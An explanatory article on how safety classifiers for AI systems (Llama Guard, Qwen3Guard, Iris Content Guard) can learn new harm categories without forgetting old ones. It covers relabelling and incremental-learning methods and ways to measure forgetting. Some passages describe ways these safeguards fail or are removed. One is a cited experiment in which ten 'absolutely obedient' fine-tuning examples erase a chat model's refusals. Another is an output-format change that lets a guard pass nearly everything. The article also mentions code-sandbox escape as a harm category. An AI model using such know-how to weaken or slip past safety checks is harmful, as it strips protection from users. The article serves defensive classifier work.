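# Can safety classifiers learn new harm categories without forgetting old ones?

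## Guard models and the harm categories they are built on

A guard model, also called a safety classifier or guardrail, is a classifier that labels each prompt (the user's message to an AI system) or response (the system's reply) as safe or harmful. It runs separately from the system it protects. If the guard model flags a prompt, the surrounding software can refuse the request before the main system answers. If it flags a response, the software can withhold it.

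Most guard models work from a taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories such as self-harm, fraud and hate speech. Developers have to choose a taxonomy before they can label training data, but it usually changes later as products gain new abilities and people find new ways to misuse them. Developers must then make the guard model detect the new harms without getting worse at detecting the old ones.

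Weak guard models can now delay a product's release. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, has paused general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers. In the passage that appears in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he calls the classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. An update that closed one gap but opened another would not bring such a company closer to release.

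### The verdict and the category

Meta's Llama Guard, which dates from December 2023, takes one block of text with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI system's, the conversation, and the required answer format (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). The verdict can depend on whose messages are judged. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions followed by a polite refusal is a harmful prompt with a safe response.

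The model first writes "safe" or "unsafe" on a line of its own. If it writes "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. Because the model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the operator can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score and compare it with any cut-off.

A guard model outputs a verdict and a category label, and the label can be wrong when the verdict is right. If the model files a request for a forged prescription under privacy, the software still blocks the request, but the user gets the wrong explanation. Inan and colleagues met this problem when they tested Llama Guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled with its own categories. They asked about one category at a time and counted a wrong category as an error even where "unsafe" was correct. The scores were lower than for the verdict alone,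 partly because the two taxonomies differed. Llama Guard had no separate categories for hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence.

A guard model can also be good at judging whether content is harmful but poor at identifying a particular category of harm. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) tested the category labels of its guard model, Qwen3Guard, on a separate set of harmful items. The model labelled most categories well but did poorly on copyright, which the team attributes to how rarely copyright violations occur.

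Whether a guard model can identify the right harm category but still label the text safe depends on its architecture. Llama Guard's output ends after "safe", so a harmful text that it mistakenly labels safe gets no category. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which checks a response while the main system is still writing it, as having two output layers on one shared network, one for safety and one for the harm category. In principle, the category layer could identify the harm while the safety layer labels the text safe.

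Products need a guard model's harm category label as well as its verdict on whether content is safe. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) point out in *AEGIS2.0* that the software around a guard model usually has to tell the user why it blocked a request. Labels also let an operator screen for some harms and not others, as Meta recommends for Llama Guard 3 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's figures suggest that protection can be uneven across categories. With the guard model screening both prompts and responses, violations by the largest Llama 3 model fell by 91% for hate but by 62% for suicide and self-harm.

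Changing the category list can also change the safe-or-harmful verdict, not just the category label. When Ghosh and colleagues added finer categories to the list in their guard model's input, the verdict improved too. They attribute this to one test set containing harms, such as phishing and malware, that the shorter list had left out.

### Three designs

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are generative models, each trained on a single taxonomy. Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on examples that its staff had labelled under six categories. In some examples Meta removed the violated category from the input and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories listed in the input. Qwen3Guard has nine categories and was trained on about 1.19 million examples. It adds a middle verdict, "controversial",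 for content that some operators would allow and others would not.

An older design gives the network one output score per category. OpenAI's moderation service, in the version that Inan and colleagues used for comparison, returned a probability for each of eleven categories. Inan and colleagues used the highest of these to get a single verdict, so one high score was enough to flag an item. The verdict is therefore derived from the category scores, whereas Llama Guard produces its verdict before the categories. The taxonomy is also built into the network's structure, so a harm without its own output gets no score.

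In a third approach, the model reads a policy, a written statement of what counts as a violation, each time it classifies. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba-AAIG, 2026) describes a model with 28 default categories, to which an operator can add more in writing without retraining. Its developers had a larger model invent rules for existing examples, such as a new category or a wider definition of an old one, so that the right answer depended on the rules supplied. A model that can take a new policy as input may still apply it badly.

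The line between these designs is blurred because Llama Guard also receives its categories as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers that they can customise the list, and Inan and colleagues report success with policies that were new to the model. Yet *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, marks every Llama Guard version as lacking support for custom categories, and Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that structural changes to Llama Guard's taxonomy need retraining. These sources probably mean different things by support, since the model accepts any category an operator writes but Meta trained it on a particular list.

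### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. The invented counts below show one classifier at three thresholds, tested on 100 harmful and 900 safe items.

| Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Safe items flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
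|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 135 | 92% | 15% | 41% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. Papers on guard models routinely report F1, but it can mislead. The classifier in the table has the same rounded F1 at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, but it misses 20 harmful items at one threshold and 40 at the other.

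*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 93.1% and a false-positive rate of 4.0% on English responses. When the AI system used tools, such as a search engine, recall was 88.4% and the false-positive rate was 17.6%.

Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", shows how much the cut-off can affect F1. Operators can count controversial items as harmful (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), which amounts to moving the threshold. In tests by the Qwen Team, switching the largest version from strict to loose mode raised its F1 on the ToxicChat prompts from 68.9 to 82.8 out of 100, but lowered it on the Aegis prompts from 91.4 to 76.0. The model was the same in both modes, but the people who labelled ToxicChat were more permissive than those who labelled Aegis. A change in F1 after an update may therefore reflect a shifted cut-off, even if the model is no better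 or worse at telling harmful from safe.

Overall recall also barely changes when a classifier stops catching a small category, which matters more as the taxonomy grows. Of the 13,997 prompts that Meta labelled for the first Llama Guard, 6,769 were harmful, and only 89 of those concerned suicide or self-harm. A classifier that went from catching all 89 to catching none would lose about 1.3 percentage points of overall recall. Detecting forgetting, a loss on earlier categories after training on later ones, therefore requires measuring each category separately.

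### How Llama Guard's taxonomy changed

Meta has revised Llama Guard's category list more than once. The original six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues presented these as a sample taxonomy and did not claim that they covered every harm.

*R-Judge* (2024), a benchmark of risk awareness in AI agents, lists eleven categories for version 2. Version 3 uses the same eleven plus defamation and elections, which together are the 13 hazards in the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta also trained version 3 on a fourteenth category of its own, code interpreter abuse, because Llama models had begun to use tools. For example, a user might try to get a model to run code that breaks out of its isolated environment.

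| Version | Year | Base model | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2, 7B | 6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3, 8B | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4, 12B | 14 |

The move to the MLCommons list added categories for privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice (financial, medical or legal), which had no counterpart among the original six. It also split violence and hate into two categories and removed the separate categories for guns and drugs. Meta's guide to version 3 puts weapons crimes and drug crimes under non-violent crimes, and reserves "indiscriminate weapons" for weapons of mass destruction. Instructions for making an unlicensed firearm are harmful under both taxonomies, but the correct label is different in each.

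Some of the added categories are also harder to learn than others. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), which describes a compressed version for small devices, Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require current factual knowledge. For example, a classifier cannot tell from the wording alone whether a polling date is wrong. Coverage can also differ within a generation. Meta did not optimise the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 for code interpreter abuse, and directs developers who need that category to the 8-billion-parameter version.

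New categories can also emerge during labelling. Ghosh and colleagues started with 12 core categories and gave annotators an "Other" option with space for a written description. They later sorted those descriptions into nine more categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation.

Meta built each new guard model from a different base model instead of extending the previous guard. The base models listed in *TRACE* (see the table above) differ between versions, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Llama Guard 3 as a Llama 3 model fine-tuned for safety classification. Meta did reuse data, starting version 3's training set with the English examples from the first Llama Guard and adding material for other languages and for tool use. The new model could therefore learn old and new categories together, which is much easier than adding a category to a finished classifier.

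That makes it hard to infer the effect of added categories from the differences between versions. *R-Judge* found that version 2 performed better than version 1 and suggests the longer category list may be why, but the base model had also changed. In the Qwen Team's comparison, Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 than Llama Guard 3 on all seven English prompt benchmarks, with an average of 75.9 against 79.4. New categories can't explain the drop, since Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for version 4 lists the same fourteen. The base model and the training data were different, and version 4 also had to handle images, as NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* documentation notes.

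## What adding a harm category changes

Adding a harm category can mean any of four things, and each affects the old training labels differently.

A new category may cover content that the old taxonomy treated as safe. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced an "illicit" category for advice on how to commit wrongdoing, with "how to shoplift" as an example. The earlier version had no category for theft, so the correct output for that phrase changed from no flag to a flag.

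Splitting or renaming an old category can change a text's category label, but not whether the text counts as harmful. When Meta divided Llama Guard's "violence and hate" category in two, an insult aimed at a religious group stayed harmful, but its correct label became "hate". Categories can also merge. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo and reduced 19 categories to 15, partly by joining hate speech and discrimination.

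A developer can also change what a category covers without renaming it. Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, counts disordered eating as self-harm. An operator switching from a narrower definition would have to start flagging advice on hiding an eating disorder. Category definitions differ a lot between policies. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) report in *Iris Content Guard* that two language models checked ten public benchmark sets against Iris's policy, and both rejected the original label on about 16% of items. Most of those items were labeled harmful in the benchmark but were safe under Iris's policy.

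The fourth change is detecting an existing harm in a new form, such as an image. OpenAI's 2024 update also extended the violence, self-harm and general sexual content categories from text to images, but not the category for sexual content involving minors. A photograph of self-injury belongs in the same category as a written description of it, but a text-only classifier cannot process the photograph.

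### Three kinds of incremental learning

Researchers who study how models learn in stages distinguish three settings. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) defines them by the information the model has when it answers. In the paper, each stage of training data is a context. X stands for the possible inputs, C for the contexts and Y for the possible answers within a context.

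- In task-incremental learning, the model receives the context along with the input, so it learns a mapping X × C → Y.
- In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers are the same in every context and the model doesn't need to know which context it is in. The mapping is X → Y.
- In class-incremental learning, the model must work out both the context and the answer, X → C × Y. In practice it has to choose among all the classes it has met so far.

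For example, a model might learn cats and dogs first, then cows and horses. In the task-incremental version, someone tells it which pair an animal comes from. In the class-incremental version, it must also distinguish cats from cows, which it never saw together in training. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) ranks the task-incremental setting as the easiest and the class-incremental setting as the hardest.

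One update to a guard model can belong to two of these settings at once. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits that a model learns two at a time. With the same data, the problem is domain-incremental if the model only has to classify each digit as even or odd, and class-incremental if it has to identify the digit. A guard model's verdict is like the even-or-odd answer, because "safe" and "unsafe" are always the only options, while its category label is like the digit.

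| Change | Example | Correct verdict | Correct category | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | "How to shoplift" | Safe, then harmful | None, then illicit | Class-incremental |
| Split category | Insult to a religious group | Harmful throughout | Violence and hate, then hate | Class-incremental, for the label only |
| Moved boundary | Advice on hiding an eating disorder | Safe, then harmful | None, then self-harm | None |
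| New form | Photograph of self-injury | Harmful throughout | Self-harm throughout | Domain-incremental |

A pure renaming needs no learning at all, since the software can translate the old label into the new one.

Task-incremental learning applies to moderation when the software checks for one category at a time. The model is then told which category to check for, and a developer can train a separate network for each one. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that separate networks do not forget at all. However, a user's message arrives without a category label, so the software must either run every detector or choose which ones to run.

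A moved boundary fits none of the three well, because the correct verdict for the same text changes. No function from text to verdict can give both the old and new verdicts, so a good update has to make the model forget the old one. This conflict disappears if the model also reads the policy, which acts as the context in X × C → Y, because each verdict is correct under its own policy.

### Old "safe" labels that become wrong

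Most research on class-incremental learning uses what van de Ven and colleagues call the "academic" setting, in which the training stages do not overlap. For example, a model learns cats in one stage and cows in another, and no cow appears in the first stage with the label "not an animal". This assumption fails for guard models because "safe" is a class at every stage, and it shrinks whenever developers define a new harm. Some records correctly labelled "safe" under the old taxonomy then contradict the new data.

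Suppose a developer has 50,000 old records labeled "safe", and 1% of them violate a new category. The developer collects 1,000 new positives, meaning examples that violate the category, and trains on everything together. The training set now contains 1,500 positives, and 500 of them, or a third, are wrongly labeled "safe". A spot check would probably miss the problem, since a random sample of 100 old records would contain about one of the 500.

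If the old and new positives look alike and count equally in training, a well-fitted classifier will give such content a score of about 1,000 / 1,500, or 0.67. It would flag the content at a threshold of 0.5 but miss it at 0.8. If 3% of the old records violated the category, there would be 1,500 wrong labels and 1,000 right ones, so the score would fall to 0.4 and the classifier would miss the content at 0.5 too.

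Keeping more old data makes this worse, although old data normally protects the old categories. With 100,000 old records and the same 1% rate, there would be as many wrong labels as right ones. The wrong labels also distort testing. If the developer measures false positives on other records from the same old pool, a perfect classifier will appear to wrongly flag 1% of safe items.

### How image segmentation handles the shift

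Computer vision researchers met this problem earlier. In image segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, and pixels that belong to no class are labelled "background", the counterpart of "safe". Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, observed that the meaning of "background" changes in two ways when someone adds a class. Suppose the new class is TV monitors and annotators mark only those in the new images. People in those images are then labelled background, although the model has already learned to recognise people. The model has also learned to label monitors as background, because nobody marked them in the earlier images.

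Cermelli and colleagues made three changes to standard training. Where the new annotation is "background", ordinary training raises the model's probability for background. Theirs raises the combined probability of background and all the old classes, so a person in the picture does no damage:

P + P(old class 1) + P(old class 2) + …

They also changed the distillation step, which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's output scores. They matched the old model's background probability to the new model's combined probability for background and the new classes, so the new model can recognise a monitor and still agree with the old model. They also gave each new class a copy of the background's weights, adjusted to split the old background probability equally between background and the new classes. If the old model gave a pixel a 0.9 probability of being background and monitor was the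 only new class, the updated model would start with 0.45 for each.

They tested this on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes, by training a model on 19 classes and then adding the 20th, TV monitors. The scores below measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, out of 100.

| Training method | 19 old classes | TV monitors |
|---|---|---|
| New annotations only | 6.8 | 12.9 |
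| Standard distillation | 51.2 | 8.5 |
| With the changed background loss | 57.6 | 9.9 |
| With the changed distillation as well | 66.0 | 11.9 |
| With the new starting weights as well | 70.2 | 22.1 |
| All 20 classes trained together | 77.4 | 78.0 |

The three changes brought scores on the old classes most of the way back to those from joint training, but the new class remained far behind. Adding several classes in sequence was harder. When Cermelli and colleagues started with 15 classes and added five more one at a time, the score on the original 15 fell to 35.1, compared with 79.1 for joint training.

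The changed background loss would also work less well for a guard model. Suppose annotators check a batch of records only for fraud. A record without fraud is then either safe or an example of an older harm, and the changed loss would treat both answers as equally correct. That ambiguity matters little in segmentation, but a guard model's main job is to tell safe text from harmful text. The record would teach it only that the text is not fraud, so the false-positive rate would depend heavily on how good the old model's scores were.

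### How object detection handles it

Object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise, have the same problem when old and new objects appear in the same picture. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2017), in *Incremental Learning of Object Detectors without Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of a detector that could already detect people and was then trained on images in which only the horses had boxes. Afterwards, it missed a person riding a horse. To prevent this, they kept a frozen copy of the old detector and penalised the new one when its scores differed from the copy's. They applied the penalty mainly to regions that the copy rated least likely to be background, since obvious background carried little information about the old classes.

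Adding TV monitors to a detector for 19 classes reduced average precision on the old classes from 68.4% to 25.0% without the penalty, but only to 68.3% with it. Precision on monitors reached 58.3%, compared with 73.9% when the detector was trained on all 20 classes together.

Many later methods use the old model's detections as extra labels, called pseudo-labels. *CL3DOD* (2026), which uses 3D scans of outdoor scenes, runs the frozen old detector on the new data, filters its predictions and merges them with the new annotations. The developer of a guard model could likewise use the old model to label a fraud dataset for self-harm and hate. *STAR-IOD* (2026), which works on aerial and satellite images, notes that filtering with a fixed confidence cut-off generalises badly because confidence varies so much between categories. A single cut-off could discard most of the pseudo-labels for a rare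 harm.

Pseudo-labels from the old model also cannot correct old data for the new category, because the old model has no output for it. To prepare for later classes, *Bridge Past and Future* (2024) excludes regions that might contain an unknown object from the background examples. *YOLO-IOD* (2025) goes further and groups unannotated objects into clusters that serve as provisional classes until annotators name them. Both rely on a detector's ability to locate an object without identifying it, but text has no comparable visual boundaries for locating a harm that nobody has defined yet.

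Guard model developers have an advantage if they still have the old training data, because they can correct it. Meta, for example, reused the first Llama Guard's English examples for version 3. Shmelkov and colleagues and Cermelli and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the old data is gone.

Correcting every label takes a lot of work. Mo and colleagues relabelled all 32,460 items in GuardZoo under their merged taxonomy. Three language models labelled every item, and people decided the 12,327 on which the models did not fully agree. It takes less work to train a rough detector for the new category and review only what it flags. In the example of 50,000 records, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 450 of the 500 violations and 2,475 safe records. Reviewers would read 2,925 records instead of 50,000, and 50 wrong labels would remain.

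### Leaving unlabelled categories out of the loss

A record that annotators correctly mark as harmful may still lack some of its category labels. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model trained on 192,464 unsafe rows, only 18.2% of which count towards the 14 harm categories listed. These gaps matter little for that model because it outputs only a verdict. They matter much more when a model has a separate output for each category, because the developer must decide what a missing label means.

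Iris Content Guard has 14 such outputs, each a score between 0 and 1. Ovalle and colleagues trained it partly on 60,361 records that a panel of language models had labelled. A safe record counts as a negative in all 14 categories. A harmful record counts as a positive in each category it was labelled with, and as a negative in at most one other, which must be unrelated to those labels. They call this negative a "far zero". Training ignores the remaining categories. For one record, the loss can be written as

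loss = −Σₖ mₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

where k runs over the 14 categories, pₖ is the model's score, and yₖ is 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The mask mₖ is 1 if the record has a label for category k and 0 if it does not. A phishing email with the label "fraud" might have a 1 for fraud, a far zero for biological weapons and no target in the other 12 categories.

Not counting every missing label as a negative helps because harms overlap. Phishing is also illegal, and 35.17% of the unsafe items in GuardZoo fall into more than one category. If a phishing email had no label for illegal activities and that counted as a negative, the classifier would learn to give a crime a low score in that category. Ovalle and colleagues treat two categories as related if records often violate both, so a negative label for an unrelated category is unlikely to be a mistake of this kind.

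The rule also protects rare categories. If 50 of 14,000 harmful records concerned one rare harm, treating missing labels as negatives would give that category 13,950 negatives from the other harms. Iris's rule allows a category no more far zeros than it has positives, so this one would get at most 50. Some far zeros are probably still useful, since an output trained with only safe records as negatives could learn to respond to harm in general. Ovalle and colleagues do not report a version of Iris trained without the rule, so the rule's effect on accuracy is unknown.

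The rule would not by itself make it safe to add a fifteenth category. Iris treats safe records as negatives for every category, which is reasonable when the labelling panel has judged them against the full policy. Nobody has judged the old records against the new category, so applying the same rule to them would bring back the 500 wrong labels. The developer could instead mask the new category on all 50,000 old safe records. The classifier's output for that category would then have 1,000 positives and almost no negatives to train on, and could learn to flag nearly everything.

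Relabelling a sample would avoid both problems. If reviewers checked a random 5,000 of the old safe records, they would find about 50 violations and confirm about 4,950 negatives. The other 45,000 could stay masked for the new category and still serve as negatives for the original 14. Reviewers would also need to check some old harmful records, because the developer must know which existing categories overlap with the new one to choose far zeros.

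Some guard models can't use a mask. Llama Guard, for example, gives its verdict first, so each training record needs a complete verdict. An old record is still correct if its input contains the old list of categories. Its answer can contradict the list only if the developer attaches the new list without rechecking the answer.

Developers can also add categories without rechecking the samples marked safe. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) had a language model add labels for harm categories and attack methods to an existing dataset, but only to samples already marked unsafe. Any harmful text that the original annotators had marked safe would have kept that label.

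### When the old model already flags the new harm

A new category may cover content that the old model already flags under another name. Some of Iris's categories overlap in this way. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 84 of 110 harmful requests about illegal activities. The illegal-activities score was high enough to flag 73 of them, and the other 11 were caught only through another category. For sexual content, Iris caught 83 of 96 requests, 12 of them only through another category. For biological weapons, the category's own score was high enough to flag every request that Iris caught.

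Suppose a developer adds a category for romance scams and finds that the old model already flags 700 of 1,000 collected examples as fraud. Those 700 were already correctly flagged as harmful, so for them the update only splits an old category. Only the other 300 are harm that the old model missed. If the developer reported 90% recall on romance scams after the update without mentioning that it was 70% before, the update would look far more effective than it was.

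Training could also damage the fraud category. If the developer relabels the 700 examples from "fraud" to "romance scam" and marks them as negatives for fraud, the model learns to lower its fraud score for texts about deceiving people out of money. Keeping both labels or masking the fraud label on those examples avoids this. Neither fix works for a model that must choose a single category, so it has to learn the boundary between the two.

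Methods that rely on the old model's output need adjusting too. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection*, found that old detectors often assign new objects to similar old classes. For example, a detector trained on oranges may label an apple as an orange. They warn that copying all of the old model's outputs inflates its confidence in the old class. Cermelli and colleagues' method has a related weakness because they choose starting weights on the assumption that the old model labels new content as background, though they make an exception for new classes that closely resemble an old one. For romance scams, the weights for "fraud" would probably be a better starting point than those for "safe".

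The old model's flags do not show whether the old policy covered romance scams. If it did, the old data labels them "harmful", and those labels remain correct. If the policy treated them as safe, the 700 flags were false positives that are correct under the new policy, and the old data may contain similar messages labelled "safe". Further training on that data could teach the model to stop flagging them. The developer therefore has to check the old annotations as well as the old model's output before deciding which records to relabel.

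## How forgetting is defined and measured

After relabelling the data and training a new guard model on it, a developer can compare the new model with the old one category by category. The developer should test both models on the same items, labelled under the new taxonomy, so that newly correct flags do not count as errors. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues more generally that a measure of forgetting should count lost information but not justified changes.

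### Scores after each update

The standard measures start from a grid of test scores. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after training stage i, where each stage adds one task and there are T stages. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined two summaries of this grid:

average accuracy = (1/T) × Σⱼ R(T, j), for j = 1 to T

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × Σⱼ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

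Average accuracy is the mean final score across tasks. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score from just after the model learned it to the end of training, so a negative value means forgetting.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured the loss from the best earlier score instead:

forgetting of task j after stage k = max R(l, j) over earlier stages l − R(k, j)

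In one example, accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, the drop from the best score to the last, while backward transfer is −0.2, the change from the first score to the last. Forgetting is usually the more relevant measure for a guard model, since users had the better protection for a while and then lost it. But the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, so this measure can show a little forgetting even when the model hasn't become less accurate.

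A model that never changes forgets nothing, so Chaudhry and colleagues also measured intransigence, the failure to learn something new. They took the score on the new task of a model trained on all the data together and subtracted the score of the model trained in stages.

The natural score for a guard model is recall on each category, reported with the false-positive rate. Accuracy on the category label needs a separate grid. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) criticizes the forgetting measure for counting confusion between similar classes as forgetting. When a guard model mixes up two harm categories, its label accuracy falls, but it still classifies the content as unsafe.

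Improvements in other categories can completely hide the loss of a rare one, as in the invented results below. A developer updates a classifier to add a new category, then retests the four old ones. The classifier wrongly flags 125 safe items both before and after the update.

| Category | Harmful items | Caught before | Caught after | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 400 | 360 (90%) | 368 (92%) | −2 points |
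| Violence | 300 | 270 (90%) | 276 (92%) | −2 points |
| Fraud | 250 | 200 (80%) | 225 (90%) | −10 points |
| Self-harm | 50 | 45 (90%) | 6 (12%) | 78 points |
| All four | 1,000 | 875 | 875 | 0 points |

Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.875 before and after the update, even though the model has almost stopped detecting self-harm. Forgetting averaged over the four categories is 16 points, which indicates a problem, but a moderate loss in every category would give the same average. The developer should therefore also report forgetting in the worst category.

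### Three causes of a lower score

Training can damage a guard model's internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes from a text before its output layer turns them into a score. If those numbers no longer separate a suicidal message from an ordinary sad one, adjusting the output won't recover the difference.

An update can also leave the classifier's representation intact but shift its scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 2 for harmful items and 0 for safe items. At a threshold of 0.72, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 24%. If an update lowers every score by 0.76, recall drops to 70% and the false-positive rate to 7%. The items still rank in the same order, so lowering the threshold by 0.76, to −0.04, restores both original figures.

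If only the harmful scores fall, recall drops by the same amount, but a new threshold cannot repair the damage:

| Change to the scores | Recall at 0.72 | False positives at 0.72 | False positives once recall is back at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 24% | 24% |
| All fall by 0.76 | 70% | 7% | 24% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 0.76 | 70% | 24% | 52% |

A test that reports only recall would miss the difference between the last two rows, which appears in a measure of ranking. The chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random safe one is 92% in the first two rows and 81% in the third.

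If an update lowers the scores for self-harm but not for fraud, correcting this by moving the threshold also requires a separate score for each category. Iris Content Guard has these, but Llama Guard has a single "unsafe" score, so its threshold can't be moved for self-harm alone.

Generative guard models can also fail because the format of their answers changes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Llama Guard on new examples whose answers begin with an explanation. The first token might then usually be "The", and the probability of "unsafe" as the first token would be close to zero for both harmful and safe texts. Software that blocks a message only when the answer starts with "unsafe" would let almost everything through. The developer can detect this by counting malformed answers separately from "safe" verdicts.

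### What probes can show

Researchers often use a linear probe to check whether a network has kept a representation. They freeze the network, train a new linear classifier on its representations of the old data, and test it on held-out items. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures representation forgetting as the probe's accuracy before the network learns a new task minus its accuracy afterwards.

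Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, used probes to re-examine more than 20 incremental learning methods on language models with up to 1.21 billion parameters. In one experiment, models learned to classify requests by intent in 15 stages, with new intents at each stage. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models' accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%, while the accuracy of a linear probe stayed near 91%. They traced the loss to the output layer, where training had pushed the weights for old classes away from positions that worked.

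One method fine-tuned the model only in the first stage, then froze it, and froze each set of output weights after it was learned. The best version, which also reserved outputs for future classes, reached 84.5% without storing old examples, compared with 9.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse when old and new classes overlapped, as "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet" did in one dataset. Harm categories such as fraud and romance scams overlap in the same way.

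The 91% is weaker evidence of survival than it seems, because a probe on the same model also scored 91% before the incremental training began. Most of what the probe found probably came from the original pretraining. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, correct for this by dividing the loss by the gain:

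relative forgetting = (score after learning − later score) / (score after learning − score before learning)

If probe accuracy on self-harm rises from 85% to 90% during training and later falls to 86%, the loss is only 4 points but 80% of the gain. Hess and colleagues trained image networks on 19 tasks in sequence and measured forgetting as the share of the gain that was lost. Except on the first few tasks, forgetting was about as severe in the representations as in the outputs. Hess and colleagues also trained networks on the same sequence with one task left out. After a few more tasks, probes on the omitted task worked almost equally well whether or not the network had ever trained on it.

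A probe's baseline accuracy can be high even for a class the network never trained on. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe identified one class of images 98% of the time in the original network and 45% of the time in a network retrained without that class. A developer who probes a guard model for self-harm therefore needs a comparison model that has never trained on self-harm.

### Forgetting that a little training reverses

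Another test is to retrain the model briefly and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

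To test whether the facts were still there, the model was trained for one pass through half of the old questions and tested on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for the model from step 150 and 96% for the model from the end of training. The practice questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts. This is called spurious forgetting, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but can no longer apply it to the task.

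They found a similar pattern in a chat model's refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard test, for a safety score of 100%. Training it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant reduced the score to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99%.

This recovery test is harder to interpret for a guard model because examples of self-harm resemble each other, whereas one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Training on half of the self-harm examples could teach the category from scratch, and the model would then do well on the other half even if it had forgotten everything. To check for this, a developer would have to give the same examples to a model that had never learned the category and compare how fast the two improve.

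A late 2026 paper by Luo, Lee and colleagues, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, helps to explain when forgetting is reversible. They trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after step 100. The model recovered immediately if they put French back into the training data before this deterioration, and much less well if they did so later.

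In experiments with an artificial grammar, the time until the output changed was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the time until the representation decayed was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time until the output changes and quadruple the time until the representation decays, which leaves a longer period between the two in which the damage is easy to repair.

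Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a mechanism that resembles the shifted scores above. They taught OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed, recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. In smaller models, they traced the collapse to the old facts' representations all shifting in the same direction, towards the new answers. The representations kept their positions relative to each other, so the models still stored the old facts even when they failed to recall them.

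Removing one direction from each weight update in OLMo largely eliminated the collapse. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at their manufacturer, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but the same edit restored most of those facts. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, which this edit does not undo.

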